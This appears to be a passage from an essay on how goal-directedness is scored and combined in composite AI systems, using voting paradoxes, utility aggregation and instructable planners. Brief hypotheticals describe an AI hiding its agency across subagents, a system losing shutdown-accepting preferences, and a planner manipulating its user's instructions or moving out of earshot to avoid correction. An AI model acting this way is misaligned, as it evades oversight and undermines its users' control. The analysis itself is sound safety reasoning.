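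Dennett later changed his mind about how to handle homunculi, and Figdor rejects the framework altogether. She argues that ascribing the whole's capacities to its parts is not a fallacy, and that modern homunculi explain nothing. If she is right, a mind doesn't have to consist of progressively simpler parts, but the chess program still shows that a goal-directed system can consist of such parts.

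Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker argue that psychological terms make sense only when applied to a whole animal, according to *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014). On their view, no part of a brain could want anything, whatever its goal-directedness score. But that would follow from the meaning of "want", so we could know it without measuring anything.

### Whether the goal came from somewhere else

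A sceptic could accept all the scores and still deny that the goal emerged, since a designer may have put it there or one component may have had it all along.

Kenton and colleagues give some support to both sides. They write that components that aren't agents, such as the actors and learners in advanced reinforcement learning, can together form a goal-directed system. This claim fits poorly with their analysis of an actor and a critic, where they label both as agents. They also conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, which is close to what the sceptic says.

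We can test the sceptic's explanation on the reviewers. Suppose a manager told them to approve everything because she wanted fixes to go out quickly. The company then tells the reviewers that it will now release a fix only if nine of them reject it. If they keep approving, no more fixes go out until the manager rewrites their instructions. She is the one who adapts, so the goal was hers. If the reviewers start rejecting fixes without her help, they are pursuing the goal themselves. The ten reviewers' MEG score before the change is 4.53 in either case, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

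A hidden leader is easier to find. Suppose the other nine reviewers copy whatever the first one does. The record still contains ten approvals for every fix. But if the first reviewer rejected a fix, all ten would reject it, so the first now scores 0.693 while the others still score 0. An analyst who scored every component in place would see which one was in control. She couldn't conclude that this reviewer wanted the fix released, because a switch stuck on "approve" would score the same.

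A goal can come from outside a system and still belong to the system. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* compares its runaway programs to humans, whom evolution shaped to raise children and pass on their genes. It argues that if humans ever explore the stars, they will do it for human reasons. Similarly, if a system keeps pursuing its designer's goal through changes she never foresaw, her intentions no longer explain its behaviour very well. The sceptic's reply is most convincing for systems like the obedient reviewers, which stop serving the goal as soon as circumstances change and nobody updates them.

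### Defining a part's agency by its place in the whole

*Detecting agents and subagents*, an older essay on AI control, suggests looking for agents by their importance. If someone wanted to gather resources after a given moment, the agent would be whichever part of the world at that moment was most valuable for them to know about or change.

No single reviewer is important in this sense, because changing any one of them would leave the releases as they were. The manager's instruction is far more important, since changing it would change all ten votes. According to the essay, an AI might try to hide by spreading its importance over many independent subagents. The suggested remedy is to look back in time for a strong central source of importance that later became dispersed. This would work for the reviewers if the snapshot were taken just before the manager instructed them.

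One reader objected that this was really a definition of power, and proposed instead that a part has agency to the degree that good descriptions of it predict its behaviour from its large-scale effects on the world around it. A good description is unusually accurate for its length, as "spherical" is for the Earth. To judge a description of one part, we add a perfect description of everything else and see how well the two together describe the whole.

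The reader pointed out that a chess program has a lot of agency on this definition when it is connected to a game, and little otherwise. A part of an AI might also lose its agency if someone cut it off from its tools, which matches the scores for the paperclip model. The definition improves on MEG by implying that very simple systems can't have much agency. A switch stuck on "approve" already has a short description, and describing it by a goal could hardly improve on that, yet it can get the maximum score on MEG.

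However, the definition has the same difficulty with redundancy. We can already predict from a perfect description of the other nine reviewers that the company will release the fix, so saying that the tenth "votes to get the fix released" gives us no reason to expect it to approve rather than reject. The reader admitted that the proposal replaces one difficult idea with several vague ones, and worried that giving someone an army would increase her agency. One suggested remedy was to define power separately, as how much a part affects the systems that contain it. An analyst could then say that a reviewer with no power still has a goal, but she would need to see how it votes when one of the others is missing and the company has changed its rule.

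## When goal-directed parts make a less coherent whole

The ten reviewers all work toward the same outcome. If components instead work toward opposite outcomes, each can score as fully goal-directed while the composite makes no progress toward either.

### A heater against an air conditioner

An office has a heater and an air conditioner, each with its own control program. Every hour, the heating program sets the heater to on or off. The cooling program then receives that setting and sets the air conditioner to on or off. The heater raises the temperature by one degree and the air conditioner lowers it by one. The heating program's goal is a warm room and the cooling program's is a cold one, so both machines are always on and the room stays at 20°.

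With the air conditioner fixed at "on", the temperature is 20° if the heater is on and 19° if it is off. The heating program always chooses the warmer option, so its MEG score for warmth is 0.693 nats. The cooling program has the same score for cold.

To score the pair, the analyst marks both choices as decisions. The pair leaves the temperature unchanged, as two coin flips would on average. For a known goal, MacDermott and colleagues' score depends only on average utility, so the pair scores 0 for warmth, the same as coin flips. We can check this by setting the rationality parameter β to 1. The model then gives the heater a 73% chance of being on and the air conditioner a 27% chance, so the pair's actual choices have a probability of 0.197, compared with 0.25 for two coin flips. By symmetry, the pair also scores 0 for cold.

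Now suppose the goal is to keep the room at 20°, which requires both machines to be on or both to be off. The maximum-entropy policy that always succeeds turns the heater on with probability 1/2 and makes the air conditioner match. It gives the pair's choices a probability of 1/2, so the score is ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = 0.693. If the cooling program couldn't observe the heater, a policy that always succeeds would have to fix "both on" or "both off" in advance, and the score would be 1.386.

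| Goals the analyst admits | The pair's score in nats |
|---|---|
| Warmer, or colder | 0 |
| Any goal about the temperature | 0.693 |
| Any goal about the temperature and the electricity used | 1.386 |

The last score comes from the goal of staying at 20° while using as much electricity as possible. Nobody in the building has this goal, but it predicts both choices perfectly because only one combination achieves it.

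An experiment can rule out some of these descriptions. Suppose an electrician wires the heater backwards, so that it cools the room, and both programs receive this information. The heating program leaves the heater off, the cooling program keeps the air conditioner on, and the temperature falls by a degree an hour. A single agent with the goal of keeping the room at 20° would switch both machines off.

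Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would count the two programs as one agent, because both have goals about the same temperature. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) avoids this by treating a utility as a function of a variable instead of as a variable itself. In its example, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. The two agents have opposite utility functions over the same variable, the number of bicycles.

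In their framework, an agent responds rationally to some utility function under whatever rules surround it. A constant utility function fits any behaviour, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy also changes with circumstances. This excludes a rock, but the heater and air conditioner together still qualify if the analyst counts indifference as a goal, because their joint behaviour changed after the rewiring.

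### Votes that go round in circles

The rule for combining components' choices can also make the whole less coherent. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when each voter's ranking is consistent. This could happen if three models voted on which of three providers should store a company's backups.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
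|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| Model 2 | Birch | Cedar | Ash |
| Model 3 | Cedar | Ash | Birch |

Models 1 and 3 rank Ash above Birch, models 1 and 2 rank Birch above Cedar, and models 2 and 3 rank Cedar above Ash. Each model's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop.

A salesman can exploit this with a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the buyer worse off. The company starts with Ash. The salesman offers to switch it to Cedar for £10, and models 2 and 3 accept. He then offers Birch for £10, which models 1 and 2 accept, and finally Ash for £10, which models 1 and 3 accept. The company has Ash again but is £30 poorer.

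MEG detects the loss of direction. If the three offers arrive equally often and we ignore the fees, the gains from going round the loop add up to zero, whatever utilities we assign to the three providers. Accepting every offer therefore does no better on average than flipping a coin, and the composite scores 0 for every goal about which provider it uses. Model 1 alone, with the other votes fixed, scores 2/3 × 0.693 = 0.462. Its vote decides two of the three offers, and it votes for its preferred provider both times, but the others outvote it on the third. The other two models get the same score. As with the heater, a stranger goal fits the composite better, which scores 0.693 for "always switch".

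The pump works only if the models evaluate each offer separately. If they planned for exactly these three offers, they would accept Cedar and refuse Birch, because accepting Birch would lead back to Ash, and the company would pay £10 only once. Planning ahead would protect the company from this salesman, but the majority's preferences would still form a loop.

### Consistent judges and inconsistent verdicts

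Majority voting can also make a group contradict itself about matters of fact. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. They agree that he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
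| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge on a panel can be consistent while the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. This is called the *discursive dilemma*. A scaffold that polls three models on each question separately and copies the majority answers into a report can produce the same kind of contradiction, even when no model contradicts itself.

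List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting, and they discuss the theorem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004). No procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it must work for any consistent judgments the members might hold, give every member the same influence, and treat every question by the same rule. List and Pettit compare this with an earlier theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining rankings instead of judgments.

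One way for the court to stay consistent is to vote only on the contract and the breach, then derive the verdict from those votes. It would find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree with that verdict.

This procedure can even produce a decision that every model would reject. Suppose three models review a software fix, which the company will release only if it is tested, documented and secure. Model 1 votes no on testing, Model 2 on documentation, and Model 3 on security, and each votes yes on the other two conditions. Each model alone would therefore reject the fix. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases it.

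List and Pettit's wider theory of *group agency* starts from such cases. To keep its views consistent over time, a group can't always adopt the view that most of its members hold on a question. In at least this sense, the group has attitudes of its own. It also needs a structure for forming them. *Collective Wisdom* contrasts expert panels and courts, which have voting procedures or rules of deliberation, with a random crowd of pedestrians, which has neither.

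*From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends this theory to AI, suggesting that many capable systems could plausibly form a coherent group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and motives that differ from those of its members. It leaves open how much copies of one model with different prompts would gain from working together. As the release example suggests, a procedure that makes a group more coherent can also move its decisions further from anything its members would approve, so we can't tell what the group will do by checking each member's judgement.

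### When separate goals add up to one

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about when a group's goal is a combination of its members' goals. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, gambles whose outcomes have known probabilities, and has three premises:

1. Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
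3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

*There are no coherence theorems* states the result behind the first two premises: an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that its preferences don't form loops. Continuity means that small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

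Harsanyi derived from the three premises that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers whatever every member prefers, none of the weights has to be negative. The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be.

The theorem also doesn't show that a group of goal-directed members will have a single utility function, because the second premise assumes this. The backup committee doesn't satisfy that premise, since its preferences aren't transitive. But the theorem does show what a unified group would have to be like if it respects its members' preferences.

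Suppose the heating program's utility rises by one for each degree and the cooling program's falls by one. Any weighted sum of these utilities favours as much heat as possible, favours as much cold as possible, or is indifferent to the temperature. None of them makes 20° the best temperature. But suppose instead that one program wants 21°, the other wants 19°, and each one's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference. With equal weights, the sum is

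−(T − 21)² − (T − 19)² = −2(T − 20)² − 2,

which is highest at 20°. Keeping the room at 20° is now a real joint goal. If the heating program had three times the weight, the best temperature would be 20.5°.

Even then, the office may not behave like one agent. Suppose both programs also care slightly about the electricity bill. Both would then prefer to have both machines off, which also keeps the room at 20°, so any sum of their goals with positive weights favours switching them off. But a program that switched off its machine alone would end up further from its preferred temperature, and neither can count on the other to switch off too, so both machines stay on.

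Critics also worry about how members would agree on the weights. Each program can gain by exaggerating how much it dislikes the wrong temperature. If both have the simpler utilities, they might flip a coin to decide which one controls the room. But an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin flip to both of its possible outcomes, and the loser has an incentive to back out. The usual reply is that the programs can flip the coin before they merge, and the combined system then maximises the winner's utility function. This works if something enforces the result. In a composite AI system, the scaffold might do this by disconnecting the losing program's switch.

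### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Vetoes are another way to avoid loops. Each switch between backup providers leaves one model worse off, and if that model can block the switch, the salesman earns nothing.

John Wentworth's online essay *Why Subagents?* builds a general argument on this idea. His example is a two-member committee that chooses pizza toppings and changes its order only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will trade plain cheese for either topping, and one topping for both. But whichever single topping they have, they won't swap it for the other.

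These preferences are *incomplete*, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent committee would swap pepperoni for mushrooms to save a penny, but this one wouldn't, because the pepperoni lover would object. The committee therefore has no ordinary utility function over pizzas. Still, no series of trades can leave it with the pizza it started with and less money, because both members must agree to every trade.

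Wentworth extended this to any preferences without loops over a finite number of options. The construction gives each option a position in a space with one dimension per committee member, so that the system prefers B to A exactly when B is higher in every dimension. Each dimension then serves as one member's utility function. The smallest number of dimensions that works is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizza committee.

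He thought this explained financial markets, which are very hard to exploit but have no utility function in general. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which isn't visible in the prices. Two markets with the same prices today may respond differently tomorrow because they reached those prices in different ways. A composite with a memory file can be path-dependent for the same reason.

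The argument shows that we can describe such a system as a committee, which is weaker than showing that it contains one. One person who dislikes changing her order could behave just like the two pizza lovers. Wentworth conjectured that human minds do contain negotiating parts, but incomplete preferences alone are weak evidence for that.

### Whether the committee would give up its vetoes

Wentworth later decided that his argument was wrong, because committee members can make contracts. *Why Not Subagents?* imagines John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities for three of the toppings:

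| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Yet both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If both promise in advance not to veto these trades, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. This is worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David, so both gain.

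If the second situation is more common, the promise could hurt David. Suppose it occurs three-quarters of the time. David's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25 if he always gave up his veto. If he instead agreed to give it up with probability 1/3, they would have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni would replace mushroom in the remaining quarter of cases. John's average would rise from 1.25 to 1.5, and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

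The essay concludes that such committees have an incentive to keep making contracts until their preferences can be represented by a single utility function. It also playfully replies to economists who say that real markets have no such function that a middleman could get rich by arranging these contracts, if the gains from them exist. This matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down. If a system tends to complete its preferences, this protection might not last.

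The essay acknowledges several weaknesses. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They also have to agree on how likely each offer is, or there may be no probabilities they would both accept.

One reply is that vetoing every short-term loss is an unnecessarily bad rule. John and David could instead reject any plan when another available plan is at least as good for both and better for one. If they know an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, then under this rule they swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni without a contract. They still have no settled preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. If they don't know which offers are coming, they can compare plans by their expected results.

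Defenders of the contract argument answer that this rule gradually completes the preferences, because each choice limits later ones. That may be true after enough choices, but it could take a very long time. And if the members never look ahead, they won't notice what they are missing, so they have no reason to sign a contract. *There are no coherence theorems* rejects the wider claim that a theorem forces such systems to become utility maximisers. It argues that none of the usually cited theorems shows that all other systems are liable to choose strategies that are worse by their own standards.

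Incomplete preferences don't have to lead to worse outcomes, but a committee of short-sighted members can miss opportunities that a farsighted designer would notice. In composites built from language models, the designer may matter more than the members, because she can replace the members' vetoes with a fixed ranking whether or not the models would have agreed to one.

### Agents built from coalitions of agents

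Theories of voting usually describe how a group of agents reaches a decision or a contract. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a theory in which the group is itself an agent in the same formal sense as its members, so that it can be a member of a larger group.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and treat the outcomes it finds likely as the ones it favours. They combine agents by *logarithmic pooling*, which raises each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1 across all outcomes. The result is another probability distribution, so the combined agent can itself be part of a larger group.

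An agent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes that occur. It benefits from joining a group if this average is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution than when they follow its own. Suppose two models choose lunch. One gives pizza 80%, curry 19% and sushi 1%, and the other gives pizza 80%, curry 1% and sushi 19%. With equal weights, the pooled distribution is 90.2% pizza and 4.9% each for curry and sushi, which raises each model's welfare from −0.540 to −0.509. A simple average would give 80% pizza and 10% each for curry and sushi, and would lower each model's welfare to −0.805.

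Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can't either when there are only two outcomes, because the pooled probability of each outcome lies between the two agents' probabilities. The keener agent loses if both favour the same outcome, and both lose if they favour different ones. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, but some sets of agents can't combine successfully whatever their weights. A member made of smaller agents can also gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses.

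In the lunch example, the gains come from pooling, which concentrates probability on pizza, the models' shared favourite. Each model would score highest on this measure if pizza were certain. The measure assumes that an agent wants whatever it predicts. This is convenient for language models, which are trained to give high probability to the text that comes next, but a model can predict that a character will die without favouring that ending.

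Another theorem concerns the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make it easier to elicit the opposite character. Suppose training increases the weight of a helpful persona ("Luigi") while the model's overall behaviour barely changes. An opposing persona ("Waluigi") must then gain weight to offset the increase, unless another component that agrees with Luigi loses some. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for small changes, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. They don't claim that these personas correspond to identifiable parts of a trained network. Any distribution can be split into components in many ways, so finding one split doesn't show which of those components, if any, exist in the network.

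Jørgensen and colleagues start from causal graphs instead. They count a group as a collective agent when a simpler graph with one decision-maker faithfully reproduces what happens in the detailed graph. This gives a reason to draw an actor and its critic as one agent that seeks reward, which Kenton and colleagues had allowed without arguing for it. Jørgensen and colleagues also use the method to measure how far different voting rules turn separate voters into one agent. They prove that non-trivial agency can't emerge only at the higher level, presumably because a whole can't change its policy unless some part changes too.

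A more ambitious research programme, called *coalitional agency*, would build agents from parts that have reasons to be honest with one another. The parts would bet on predictions, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what to value. The heating program would have to pay for control of the room, so exaggerating its needs could leave it with too little to bid the next time. The research programme is still mostly a sketch, and nobody has shown that parts bargaining freely would choose these arrangements.

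## A planner that takes its goals from someone else

In many composite systems, one component supplies the goal and another works out how to reach it, so the components don't have to settle on one goal from several, as committee members do. We can then describe planning capacity as a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns an action that is at least somewhat effective for that goal. A route-finding app does this for journeys. It accepts any destination, and nobody supposes that the app itself wants to go there.

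An *instructable planner* produces a good plan for any goal that someone gives it. A chatbot is a rough example, since it will suggest a plan for almost anything, though not always a good one.

### Four ways to divide the work

An agent also has to know its circumstances and be able to act. Either the planner or the person using it can supply each of these, which gives at least four arrangements. In all of them, the goal comes from the user or from the person the planner acts for.

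| Arrangement | Who knows the situation | Who plans | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | User | Advisor | User | A career coach |
| Planning oracle | Oracle | Oracle | User | A management consultant |
| Agentic tool | Both | Mostly the tool | Tool | An assistant that books a restaurant |
| Autonomous agent for a passive party | Agent | Agent | Agent | The executor of a will |

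An advisor knows only what the user mentions. A chatbot that plans a dinner party won't allow for a guest's nut allergy unless the host brings it up. An oracle has its own information, as a consultant does after interviewing the staff. The user of an oracle doesn't have to be a person. For example, a company has a goal, to make money for its shareholders, but it can't think. Its board of directors makes decisions, and the company, as a legal entity, then formally appoints the chief executive.

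The photo sorter is an agentic tool. Its user chose the task for reasons she didn't explain, and the sorter dealt with the difficulties that came up.

In the last arrangement, the composite's goal comes entirely from a person who does nothing to pursue it. She may be in a coma while a doctor tries to respect her wishes, or dead while an executor carries out her will. An analyst can't give her a MEG score because she makes no decisions, yet the executor's actions all depend on what she wanted.

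### Telling a planner to get or avoid the cheese

A variant of the mouse example shows how the scores behave when the goal is an input. A planner replaces the mouse, and the cheese is again on the left or right with equal probability. A user who can't see the cheese says "get" or "avoid", and the planner, which can see it, always obeys.

First, take cheese as the target, and let q be the proportion of trials in which the user says "get". The planner then reaches the cheese in a proportion q of trials. A goal about cheese alone gives no reason to treat the two instructions differently, so the best prediction is that the planner heads for the cheese with probability q, whatever the user says. The planner's score is

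ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

If the user always says "get", the score is 0.693 nats. If she says "get" 80% of the time, the score is 0.193, the same as for the mouse that went the wrong way one time in five, even though the planner has made no mistakes. If she says "get" and "avoid" equally often, the score is 0.

If the target also includes the instruction, the best-fitting utility function gives +1 for cheese after "get" or no cheese after "avoid", and −1 otherwise. The planner always makes the single best move under this function, so it scores 0.693 even when the instructions are balanced.

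The user's score depends on the planner. Suppose she wants the cheese and always says "get". If the planner doesn't receive her instruction, her choice has no effect on the outcome and she scores 0. If the planner follows her instruction, "get" leads to cheese and "avoid" doesn't, so she scores 0.693.

When the user and the planner are scored together, the maximum-entropy policy that always gets the cheese has the user say either word with probability 1/2 and the planner go to the cheese whichever word the user says. This policy gives the pair's actual choices a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for coin flips, so the pair's score for cheese is ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = 0.693. The user and the planner each get the same score when the other is held fixed.

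The scores don't add up because the planner could have fetched the cheese without being told. This changes if the user knows something that the planner doesn't. Suppose she wants the cheese on only half of the trials and always says truthfully whether she does. The target is now the cheese and her wish together. The pair can satisfy her every time only if her words reveal her wish and the planner understands them. Two policies achieve this, one in which the words keep their usual meanings and one in which both sides swap them. Both are deterministic, so the usual one predicts both choices with certainty, and the pair scores 0 − ln(1/4) = 1.386, which equals the sum of the individual scores.

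| What the analyst scores | Target | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, when the user always says "get" | Cheese | 0.693 |
| Planner, with balanced instructions | Cheese | 0 |
| Planner, with balanced instructions | Cheese and instruction | 0.693 |
| User who always says "get", without the planner | Cheese | 0 |
| User who always says "get", with the planner | Cheese | 0.693 |
| The pair, always getting the cheese | Cheese | 0.693 |
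| The pair, serving a wish that varies | Cheese and wish | 1.386 |

The planner's move depends equally on the instruction and on which side the cheese is on, since changing either one reverses it. If someone moves the cheese, the planner changes direction and the result stays the same. Changing the instruction changes the result as well as the direction, which is why the instruction is a goal and the cheese's location is only a fact.

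A *replacement test* uses this difference to find out what each component contributes. The experimenter replaces one component and checks whether the goal or the competence changes. If she replaces the user with someone who hates cheese, the pair avoids the cheese as reliably as it used to get it. If she replaces the planner with a coin, the pair gets the cheese only half the time. So the goal came from the user and the competence from the planner. A planner that always went to the cheese would fail to follow the new user, and would score 0.693 for cheese even with balanced instructions.

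### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that all goal-directed things get their direction from outside, from a larger surrounding structure they call a field. For example, a dung beetle carrying its dung away from the pile keeps a straight course over stones and through grass by following the polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way. A beetle needs its eyes, nerves and legs, but none of them contains information about which way leads away from the pile, so we can't tell from its anatomy where it will go. Similarly, someone could study the cheese planner's program without learning whether the next trial will end with cheese.

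Babcock and McShea distinguish goal-directedness from agency, which they define as a system's control over itself. If a rip current carries a swimmer out to sea, her movement is goal-directed, but not through her own agency. If she swims out to escape noisy children, she is acting as an agent because the wants that guide her are inside her. An obedient planner is more like the swimmer carried by the current, although it controls the details of its route. The user and the planner together are more like the swimmer escaping the children, because the source of direction is inside the system.

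It follows that outside direction reduces agency. Babcock and McShea accept that a bacterium following a trail of food has less agency than one wandering aimlessly where there is no food, even though the wanderer will starve. By the same reasoning, a chatbot would have more agency while waiting for a message than while carrying out a request. This seems odd, but it is less of a problem because Babcock and McShea don't treat agency as a measure of success.

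It is also unclear whether an instruction is a field. Their fields are physical structures that surround whatever they direct, and the word "get" doesn't surround the planner. Under their definition of control, which they take from Dennett, A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. This fits an instruction better, but it also means the cheese controls the planner as much as the user does. To single out the user, we have to look at the result as well as the planner's moves.

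### Whether obedience is a goal

With balanced instructions, the planner scores 0.693 for cheese and instruction together. This might suggest that it does have a permanent goal, to follow instructions.

The score is weak evidence for this. A lamp also scores 0.693 for light and switch together, because its wiring turns the light on when the switch is up and off when it is down. We can tell the two apart with an obstacle. If someone blocks the direct route to the cheese, a good planner takes another, but a lamp with a broken wire stays dark. Taking another route shows that the planner pursues whatever result the user has asked for, but not that obedience is a further goal.

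Two planners could obey equally well for different reasons. An *adopter* has no goal until it receives an instruction, then takes on whatever goal the instruction contains. A *matcher* always has the same goal, which is that results match instructions. The two behave alike until they can influence what the user says.

Suppose the floor is icy, so a planner told to get the cheese succeeds only 75% of the time, but one told to avoid it always succeeds. If the user gives each instruction half the time, both planners fulfil (75% + 100%)/2 = 87.5% of requests. Now suppose that ringing a bell before the user speaks makes her say "avoid". The matcher can fulfil every request by ringing the bell each time. The adopter has no goal until the user speaks, so it has no reason to ring the bell.

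Both planners would get the same MEG scores from the original trials. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues could distinguish them, because only the matcher changes its rule for ringing the bell when the bell begins to affect the user. So "do as told" can be a goal, but watching a planner obey isn't enough to establish that it has that goal.

### What a planner has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach many different goals, if it is competent enough, must contain a model of how its environment works. Their agent is a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action, which makes it an instructable planner.

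The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between states never change. A goal can be to reach certain states, immediately or eventually. It can also be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a repair robot's goal might be to complete ten steps that fix a machine or to find an engineer. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

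Given such an agent, an algorithm can estimate the probability P that a certain action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The algorithm works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often the planner slips on the ice. She tells it to go right 100 times and either slip at most k times or slip more than k times, and to show its choice by its opening move. If it slips 25% of the time, a competent planner will choose "more than k" when k is well below 25 and "at most k" when k is well above it. She can work out the slip rate from the value of k at which the choice switches, without looking inside the planner.

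If the slip rate is 25%, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success on sequences of 101 subgoals gives an estimate of that rate within 6.5 percentage points. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success, but on sequences of 1,001 subgoals, gives an estimate within 6.1 points. So even an unreliable planner must contain a lot of information about its environment if it can handle very long tasks.

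Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still accurate on average. The estimates improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

A planner that only has to reach its goal on the next step doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect planner of this kind may reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. The cheese planner makes only one move, so it could be a table with four entries.

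The theorem concerns what an agent knows and doesn't address what it wants. Someone supplies a goal at every stage, and the proof doesn't depend on what the agent would do without one. Richens and colleagues add that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, only that its policy contains the information. They also assume that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which the photo sorter can't.

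Still, the theorem matters for anyone who hopes to make a planner safe by limiting its instructions. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of goals, and an accurate model is enough, in principle, to plan for any other goal. A planner trained on a few harmless tasks could therefore contain most of what it needs for harmful ones.

### Predictors, planners and people

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI could be many services that each perform a limited task, instead of a single agent with goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that is even less like an agent. According to *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), it would explain the world from observations but never act to please people or fulfil ideals. Bengio and his colleagues think it could help with research and protect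 people from misaligned agents. MacDermott and colleagues also include Dennett among those who have called for explicitly non-agentic systems.

Human behavior gives some support to the idea that planning can be separate from wanting. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get into her house without wanting to burgle it. She would be bad at protecting the house if she couldn't put her own goals aside. Professional advisers are supposed to put theirs aside when they plan for clients.

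In the burglary example, a homeowner and a burglar can ask an oracle, a system that only gives advice, the same question, get the same answer, and use it for opposite purposes. The answer's effect depends on a goal that the oracle doesn't have. The example therefore also answers the objection that an oracle is either useless, because nobody acts on its answers, or as much an agent as any other system.

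A weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss, because a predictor is easy to turn into a planner. Someone could ask a predictor how likely the mouse is to get the cheese if it goes left or if it goes right, and write a short program that picks the better direction. If the program also carries out the move, the composite pursues the cheese. So keeping a system non-agentic depends on controlling what people attach to it, as well as on how it works inside. The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers the reverse case, giving a way to get a predictor from a capable planner.

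The analogy with people is limited too, because it shows only that someone can plan for a goal she doesn't have, not that anything can plan well with no goals at all. The homeowner can plan a burglary without wanting one, but she does it to serve other goals of her own. Even professionals don't always put their own goals aside, which is why there are rules about conflicts of interest.

Separating a planner from the rest of an agent may also be inefficient. The relevant facts about a situation depend on the goal, and a good plan often begins with gathering information. A planner that receives a fixed description of the situation can't use anything the description leaves out. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about connecting a language model to ordinary software through text. Connecting them this way makes the parts easier to exchange and govern, but it can create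 bottlenecks and make the system sensitive to how the parts are connected.

Tests of AI agents usually don't measure intelligence and agency separately, though it would help if they did. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* points out that these tests mix the two by recording reasoning ability, choice of tools and how many tasks a system completes. A good instructable planner could do very well on all of these measures without having any goals of its own.

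### Long tasks, subgoals and training

If a task takes more than one move, the user may change her mind partway through, saying "get" and then "avoid". A planner that has adopted the goal of having the cheese at the end has a reason to prevent her from saying "avoid", and might, for instance, move out of earshot. The matcher doesn't have this problem if its goal is to match her latest instruction, though it may still steer her towards instructions that are easy to follow. One remedy is to include in the goal when it should change, such as "Get the cheese unless I tell you otherwise, and check with me if the door is locked." But this relies on the user to foresee when she might want to intervene.

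Long tasks also make it less clear whose goal the planner is following. Suppose a scaffold calls a model forty times, and the model passes the task to the next call in notes. If each set of notes preserves the user's goal with probability 0.99, the probability that all forty do is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. In the other third of cases, the later calls follow an instruction that no person gave. The scaffold can prevent this by including the user's own words in every call.

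A planner told to get cheese from behind a locked door will fetch the key as a subgoal, even if it has no separate goal of collecting keys. An analyst can check for such a goal by changing the instruction from "get" to "avoid" and seeing whether the planner leaves the key alone. The model that Arghal and colleagues studied didn't entirely pass this kind of test, since it sometimes picked up a key in mazes with no door.

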